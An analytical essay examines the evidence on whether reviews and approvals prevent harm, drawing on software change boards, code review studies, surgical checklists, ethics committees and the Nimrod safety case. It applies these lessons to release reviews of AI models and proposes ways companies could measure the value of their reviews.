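Comparing changes that got a careful review with changes that didn't can make review look harmful, because companies look hardest at their riskiest changes. Suppose a company reviews all its risky changes and none of its routine ones. Risky changes cause an incident 10 percent of the time without review and 5 percent of the time with it, while routine changes cause an incident 1 percent of the time. The reviewed changes would then cause incidents five times as often as the unreviewed ones, even though review halved their risk.

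The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a British regulator, found a similar pattern in *Implementing technology change*, which analysed more than a million changes that a sample of financial firms made to their computer systems in 2019. Of nearly 68,000 "major" changes, 3.8 percent caused an incident, compared with 1.6 percent of all changes, although major changes generally got more scrutiny. The firms attributed the higher rate to the complexity of major changes, which is a much more plausible cause than the scrutiny.

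Comparing whole organisations has the same problem. A company that reviews carefully may also hire better engineers and test more. Another may have added reviews because its software kept failing. Researchers have several ways of separating the effect of review from such differences:

| Design | What researchers compare | What can still mislead them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | Changes or teams that get extra review by chance, and the rest | Too few failures to show a difference |
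| Staggered introduction | Teams that have started the review and teams still waiting, ideally in random order | Teams that copy the review before their turn |
| Cut-off | Changes just above and just below the size that triggers a review | People who split a change to stay below the limit |
| Before and after | One organisation at two times | Anything else that changed in between |
| Survey or regression | Different organisations or pieces of software, allowing for known differences | Differences that nobody measured |

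The best way to test whether review prevents harm is to choose at random which changes are reviewed, because the reviewed and unreviewed groups then otherwise differ only by chance. A cut-off that determines which changes need review can work almost as well, since changes just above it are much like those just below. However, most of the evidence on review comes from surveys, regressions and before-and-after studies, which are weaker tests.

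### Approval boards in software companies

Many companies require a change advisory board, a group from outside the team that wrote the software, to approve significant changes to live systems. DORA, a research group now part of Google Cloud, surveyed almost 1,000 people in the industry about this practice for *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019*. Respondents whose organisations required approval from such a board or a senior manager were 2.6 times more likely to belong to the lowest of four performance groups. DORA found no evidence that formal approval was associated with a lower share of failed changes.

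DORA's explanation is that slow approvals lead teams to release changes in large batches, which are riskier. Its survey data supported this, and the FCA found that firms with smaller, more frequent releases had fewer failures.

The survey is weaker evidence than the 2.6 figure suggests. DORA ranks performance partly by how fast and how often a team releases software, so a slow approval process lowers a team's ranking even if it prevents failures. The survey also covered each organisation at only one moment, so it can't show whether approvals came before or after failures, and DORA notes that organisations often respond to failures by adding approvals. DORA recruited respondents through mailing lists and social media, and Google Cloud sells tools for the automated delivery that DORA recommends. The result still shifts the burden of proof to defenders of outside approval, because approval takes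 time and they have not shown that it makes ordinary software more stable.

DORA recommends that a colleague on the same team review each change, with automated tests to catch faults early. *Streamlining change approval* keeps a role for boards in important business decisions, such as whether to accept more risk to launch sooner. The first release of a powerful AI model is closer to that kind of decision than to a bug fix, and a week's delay matters less when launches are months apart.

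The FCA found that the boards approved more than 90 percent of the major changes they reviewed, and that at some firms the board rejected no changes all year. It questioned whether such boards provide much assurance and suggested that many act more like "flight control", coordinating changes.

A high approval rate doesn't show that review prevents few incidents. Suppose the boards approved all 68,000 major changes and rejected another 7,500, about a tenth of the total. If the rejected changes were no riskier than the others, the boards prevented about 285 incidents and blocked more than 7,200 sound changes. If every rejected change would have caused an incident, they prevented 7,500. Since 2,600 incidents still happened, the boards prevented about 10 percent of potential incidents in the first case and 74 percent in the second. The records fit both cases because they don't show what the rejected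 changes would have done.

The FCA also found fewer incidents per change at firms whose governance arrangements had been in place for more than a year. That could mean review improves with practice, or that stable firms keep both their rules and their systems longer.

### Code review and later defects

There is better data on code review by colleagues, which DORA prefers, because software projects record every change. McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014), in *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, studied four releases from three open-source projects, Qt, VTK and ITK. For each component (a directory of code), they calculated the share of changes that someone had reviewed and counted the defects fixed in the six months after release. They then used regression to allow for other influences, such as the component's size, its earlier defects and how many people had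 worked on it.

More review was associated with fewer defects, but adding the share of reviewed changes to the statistical model improved it significantly in only two of the four releases. The amount of discussion seemed to matter more. In all three releases with enough data, fully reviewed components with more undiscussed changes had more defects. For one version of Qt, the model predicted five extra defects in a typical component if at least 84 percent of its changes had been approved only by the people who wrote them.

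A simple count from the same figures shows how unstable the pattern is:

| Release | Fully reviewed components with a defect | Other components with a defect |
|---|---|---|
| Qt 5.0.0 | 222 of 1,201 (18 percent) | 32 of 138 (23 percent) |
| Qt 5.1.0 | 131 of 1,175 (11 percent) | 56 of 162 (35 percent) |
| VTK 5.10.0 | 1 of 8 (13 percent) | 14 of 162 (9 percent) |
| ITK 4.3.0 | 20 of 125 (16 percent) | 4 of 93 (4 percent) |

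In the raw counts, full review looks very good in Qt 5.1.0 and harmful in ITK. The regression results don't match the counts. After McIntosh and colleagues allowed for the other influences, review coverage made no significant difference in Qt 5.1.0 but did in Qt 5.0.0, where the raw gap is small.

*An empirical study of the impact of modern code review practices*, a longer version of the study by McIntosh and his co-authors, added the reviewers' expertise and again reported a significant link between review and quality. In *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?*, Krutauz, Dey and colleagues (2020) tried to reproduce this result with the same Qt data and then with data from Google's Chrome browser. The effect of the review measures changed with the release and the choice of variables. For Qt 5.0.0, the model explained 62 percent of the variation in defects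 with the review measures and 61 percent without them. Files that had been faulty before tended to be faulty again and to get changes that nobody discussed, which could produce the link that the first study found. After discussing the new results with them, McIntosh thought the review measures were unlikely to explain more than the traditional ones.

This doesn't show that code review is useless, because researchers could mostly compare reviewed code only with other reviewed code. Reviewers had looked at 98 percent of the changes in Qt 5.0.0, and Chrome requires a review of every change. A better test would assign a second reviewer to some changes at random.

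### The surgical checklist

Surgery offers a more direct test, because hospitals count deaths and complications whether or not anyone reviews the preparations. Under the World Health Organization's 19-item checklist, the surgical team pauses at set points in an operation to confirm details such as the patient's identity and the planned procedure.

In *A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality* (2009), Haynes and colleagues followed 3,733 patients at eight hospitals around the world before the hospitals adopted the checklist, and 3,955 afterwards. Deaths fell from 1.5 percent to 0.8 percent, and complications from 11 percent to 7 percent. Falls that large are unlikely to be due to chance. But the hospitals had joined a safety programme and knew that researchers were watching, and the study had no comparison group.

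Ontario's hospitals then adopted surgical safety checklists. In *Introduction of surgical safety checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) compared the three months before and after adoption at 101 hospitals and found no significant improvement in deaths, complications, length of stay or readmissions. The complication rate went from 3.86 percent to 3.82 percent, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World*.

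Size was not the problem. The study covered 109,341 operations before the change and about 106,000 after it, and NEJM Journal Watch gives the death rate beforehand as 0.71 percent. With numbers like these, the standard error of the difference between the two periods is about

$$\sqrt{0.0071 \times 0.9929 \times \left(\frac{1}{109{,}341}+\frac{1}{106{,}000}\right)} \approx 0.00036$$

or 0.036 percentage points. If the checklist had halved deaths, as it seemed to in the eight hospitals, the drop would have been nearly ten times the standard error and impossible to miss. A fall of a tenth would have been only about twice the standard error, so the researchers could easily have failed to confirm it. A tenth is still about 75 lives in three months. Ontario's results thus rule out an effect as large as the first study's but not a useful one.

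The difference may lie in how people used the checklist. Ontario's hospitals reported almost perfect compliance. Lucian Leape, a patient safety expert at Harvard, thought that unlikely, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. A nurse can tick all 19 boxes without anyone pausing to do the checks. The programme may also have helped the eight hospitals more by changing how their teams worked together than through the list itself.

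Later studies haven't resolved whether surgical checklists prevent harm. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* reviews 25 studies. In one of them, from the United States, wound infections after bowel surgery fell from 24.1 percent to 11.5 percent. Infections across all types of surgery hardly changed, and the rate after heart surgery rose from 7.4 percent to 13.9 percent, though that could have been chance. A study that measures many outcomes will usually find one that improved. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* reviews 13 studies and lists no randomised trial.

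Arvid Haugen and colleagues ran a randomised trial at two Norwegian hospitals, introducing the checklist to five surgical specialties in random order, and published the results in 2015. Complications fell from 19.9 percent to 11.5 percent. Deaths also fell, but not significantly. This trial has the best design of these studies, and its results favour the checklist, at least when a hospital introduces it with training and close attention. An AI company that copies another's approval form should expect a result closer to Ontario's unless it also copies the training and attention that went with the form.

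### Ethics committees

A research ethics committee is more like a release review than a checklist is. People who aren't running the study read the plan, ask for changes and can refuse permission. Universities and hospitals have used these committees for decades, but there is very little evidence of how much harm they prevent.

Coleman and Bouësseau (2008), in *How do we know that research ethics committees are really working?*, pointed out that audits and accreditation schemes mainly check a committee's structure and procedures, which can't show whether it protects the people in the studies. Nicholls, Hayes and colleagues (2015), in *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness*, gathered 198 articles on ethics review and began by noting that the field had no agreed criteria for judging such review. More recently, *Aligning clinical research ethics with community-engaged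 and participatory research* reported that little or no data had been published on the outcomes of these reviews.

There is more evidence about what committees discuss. *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* describes a study by Lidz and colleagues of 104 reviews by 20 committees at large American medical institutions. The committees asked for changes to the consent form in 88 percent of them. But when a study carried more than minimal risk, 21 percent of the reviews did not address ways to reduce that risk, and half of the reviews did not compare the risks with the benefits. Members may have considered these questions privately before the meeting. Still, *Flying Blind* reports that in interviews, American committee members said they did not systematically assess a study's scientific merit, and some felt unqualified to do so.

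A committee that changes 88 percent of consent forms can look influential without preventing harm. Clearer forms are useful, but a participant can fully understand a dangerous study and still be harmed in it.

### When review becomes paperwork

Michael Power, an accounting scholar, offered a general explanation for this in his 1997 book *The Audit Society*. Auditors often check an organisation's own system of controls because the work itself is too complex or too extensive to judge. The organisation then builds procedures that are easy to check. In time the audit becomes a ritual that reassures people, and when something goes wrong, they ask for more auditing without questioning whether auditing works. Anthropic's yearly procedural audit is open to this criticism. Power was interpreting a trend, mainly in British institutions, and did not measure how many audits only provide reassurance.

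Drew Rae and Rob Alexander, two safety researchers, described a similar problem in 2017 and called it "probative blindness". An activity is probatively blind if it makes people more confident that a system is safe without giving them any evidence about whether it is. A useful test is whether any result could have changed someone's mind, because a good result isn't evidence that the system is safe if staff would have explained away a bad one.

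A review that catches few harmful changes can increase total harm by making managers feel safer. In the earlier example, the careful reviewer cut the risk that an approved change was harmful from 5 percent to 2.3 percent, while the reviewer who approved nearly everything cut it only to 4.8 percent. If managers felt safe enough after either approval to give the change to twice as many users, total expected harm would still fall slightly with the careful reviewer but would almost double with the other.

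The safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft, is the standard example of a safety case that people treated as paperwork. One Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a very hot pipe. The danger had existed for decades, and between 2001 and 2005 the Ministry of Defence had paid for a safety case that should have found it.

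Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the people involved had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, because it had flown for over 30 years. BAE Systems, which prepared most of the safety case, left more than 40 percent of the hazards "open" and more than 30 percent "unclassified". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the sign-off without having read BAE's reports. The hazard list, the outside adviser and the formal acceptance meeting did not lead anyone to deal with the hot pipe.

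The Nimrod accident doesn't show how often safety cases fail, because safety cases that work don't lead to public inquiries. Haddon-Cave thought a competent safety case would probably have prevented the accident, and he recommended shorter documents that concentrate on the main risks.

### What paperwork can still do

Even a review that stops nothing can reduce later harm through its records. Charles Haddon-Cave, who investigated the 2006 loss of an RAF Nimrod, could trace the mistakes in the aircraft's safety case because people had kept the hazard lists and minutes. Investigators who know what reviewers saw can tell whether they lacked the evidence or ignored it. A signed approval also makes it easier to hold someone liable, which gives the next approver a reason to read the file. It is uncertain how much these effects improve safety, since hospitals that carefully investigated their mistakes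 often repeated them.

People may also behave differently because they expect a review. An engineer who knows that someone will ask about sycophancy may test for it and fix the model before submitting it. The review has then worked even though the reviewer finds nothing to reject.

Good experimental evidence shows that an expected check can change behaviour. In a study published in 2007, Benjamin Olken examined more than 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads with public money. He told a randomly chosen group of villages that government auditors would certainly examine their project, compared with the usual chance of about 4 percent. Engineers then dug up samples of the finished roads to estimate what the roads should have cost. The share of spending that went missing was about 8 percentage points lower in the villages that expected an audit.

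Olken's result applies only partly to reviews of AI models. The auditors were checking for theft, which the villagers could choose to do less of, but an engineer can't remove a fault that nobody knows about. Olken also measured the roads instead of relying on the accounts, which would not have let him distinguish more honest building from more careful bookkeeping. People who expect a review of their documents may likewise improve the documents without improving the work they describe.

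### Evidence from AI companies

Review has visibly changed a few AI releases. OpenAI refused to release GPT-6.1 Astra and strengthened the safeguards on GPT-6 Astra before launch. METR's recommendations on gpt-oss changed how OpenAI tested the model, a less direct effect than changing the model itself.

An older case shows why a refusal is hard to interpret. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the largest version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse. It released the model that November, after seeing no strong evidence that people were misusing the smaller versions. The fear may have been exaggerated, or the delay may have given others time to prepare. For most refusals there is even less evidence, because the company never releases the model.

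Companies also choose which refusals to announce. Reporters cover the cancellation of a flagship model, but outsiders don't hear about a checkpoint that staff quietly retrained after a bad test. Some announced refusals may have had commercial reasons too. Outsiders therefore can't calculate what share of harmful changes review prevents, because they don't know how many reviewers faced or how many they stopped.

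In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' safety frameworks on 65 weighted criteria drawn from established practice in risk management. A company could score 54 percent by adopting all the best practices found among the 12. That is three times the median, which must therefore be about 18 percent. But the scores measure what companies promise, so a company that always follows a modest framework may be safer than a higher-scoring one that ignores its own.

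There is less evidence about whether companies keep their promises. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study that found AI companies had inconsistently fulfilled earlier voluntary commitments. They did best on marking AI-generated content, for example with watermarks, and worst on securing model weights. Outsiders can see watermarks much more easily than security measures, so part of the gap may reflect what companies disclose.

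Even perfect compliance would leave the main question open, just as accreditation does for ethics committees. Researchers would also have to show that companies that follow their frameworks cause less harm, and there are too few companies and releases for that. Suppose that 12 companies each make ten major releases a year, that 5 percent of releases do serious harm without a certain kind of review, and that the review halves this to 2.5 percent. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, a randomised trial would need about

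$$\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.05\times0.95+0.025\times0.975)}{0.025^2} \approx 900$$

releases in each group, or 1,800 altogether. At 120 a year, that would take 15 years, by which time the models would have little in common with the first ones in the trial. For catastrophes, which are far rarer, no trial of this kind could ever be large enough.

### Signs that a company could measure

A company can learn more about its own reviews than outsiders can, because it sees every proposal. The easiest measure to collect is the share of changes that reviewers reject or alter. If it stays at zero for a year, as it did for some of the British boards, someone should check whether reviewers are failing to read the files or engineers are fixing faults before review. The company should count alterations to the model, its safeguards or its permitted use separately from alterations to the wording.

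The company can also compare the faults it finds before release with those that appear afterwards. If reviewers find 40 serious faults in a year's changes, and users or monitors find another 10 within six months of release, the reviewers found 80 percent of the known faults. This share can rise because the company monitors less. If it halves its monitoring and users notice nothing more, it may find only 5 faults after release, and the reviewers' share rises to 89 percent even though they found no more faults. The company should therefore publish how much monitoring it did alongside the figure.

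A company can test its reviewers by planting faults in changes. Because it knows how many it planted, it can calculate the share that reviewers catch, though a separate team has to make sure that none reaches users. If reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted faults, their true catch rate for such faults is probably between 46 and 74 percent, which is precise enough to tell a good review from one that catches almost nothing.

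Catching a fault is only the first step towards preventing harm. Someone also has to act on the finding, and the correction has to work. If reviewers notice 60 percent of harmful changes, managers act on half of these warnings, and four out of five corrections work, the review prevents

$$0.6 \times 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.24$$

or 24 percent of the harm. Better reviewers could raise this to 40 percent at most, because managers would still ignore half of the warnings. In April 2025, OpenAI's testers noticed that something was off and the company launched anyway, so more perceptive testers might not have helped. A company should follow some planted faults all the way to the decision and count how many it would have released despite a warning.

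AI developers also have an advantage over surgeons, who can't repeat an operation on the same patient to compare results. A developer can save the version it would have released without a review, then run that version and the approved one through new tests that neither the change's authors nor its reviewers have seen. The difference in results estimates what the review achieved, at least for faults that tests can reveal.

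Randomised trials are impossible for major releases, but a company could run one on small changes. It could give every system prompt edit its normal review, assign a second reviewer to a random half, and compare how many edits in each group staff later have to reverse. A company that makes 150 such edits a month would have 1,800 in the trial after a year.
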